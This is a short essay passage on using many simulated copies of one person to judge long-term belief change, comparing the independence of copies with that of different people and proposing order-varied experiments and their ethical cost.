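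Exact copies in identical surroundings would behave identically, apart from any randomness in the computer, so a thousand of them would be no more reassuring than one. Copies with different experiences might change at different times, but they would still share the original's temperament, memories and weaknesses. If one bereavement would have been enough to make the original lose her faith, every copy would start out with the same vulnerability.

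A majority of ten copies of one person can be much more likely to change than a majority of ten different people. Suppose again that one person in ten is prone to sudden changes, with a 95 per cent chance of a jump in a hundred years, while everyone else has a 2 per cent chance. We choose someone at random, make ten copies, and follow the majority's view after a hundred years. Most of the copies will almost certainly have changed if the person is prone, and almost certainly not otherwise, so the overall chance that the majority has changed is about 10 per cent. If we choose ten different people instead, the chance is about 0.03 per cent.

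This calculation assumes that the ten people don't influence one another. If they live together, one person's conversion may set off several more, which reduces the advantage of choosing different people. But people need company to stay sane, so the designers have to compromise between providing it and keeping people's judgements independent. They could run several small communities with no contact between them, each containing different people.

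Agreement between copies is also ambiguous, since they may all have found the right answer or all have given in to the same bad argument. Commenters on Armstrong's Mahatma post disagreed about a similar problem. One pointed out that if a huge number of starting values led to only a few end points, the outcome would depend mainly on the process. Some saw this as a sign that the process was flawed, but another replied that there might be far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points.

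Varying what the copies learn, and when, would help separate these explanations. A commenter points out that hearing a hundred heartwarming stories may lead a person to care more about others, while hearing a hundred stories of cruelty may lead them to care less. If half the copies heard the kind stories first and the rest heard the cruel ones first, a lasting difference between the groups would show that their conclusions depended on the order. If the groups agreed despite the different orders, their agreement would be more convincing, but it would not rule out a weakness that all the copies shared.

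Copies would also allow experiments that psychologists can't do with living converts. Researchers could start a thousand copies of one person from the same saved state, raise the pressure on their beliefs at different speeds, and see when each one changed. They could then lower the pressure to test for hysteresis. Following each copy for ten subjective years would give ten thousand person-years of evidence about a single individual, but that evidence would cover only the first ten years after copying. If the copies could suffer, the experiment would also put a thousand people through a crisis.
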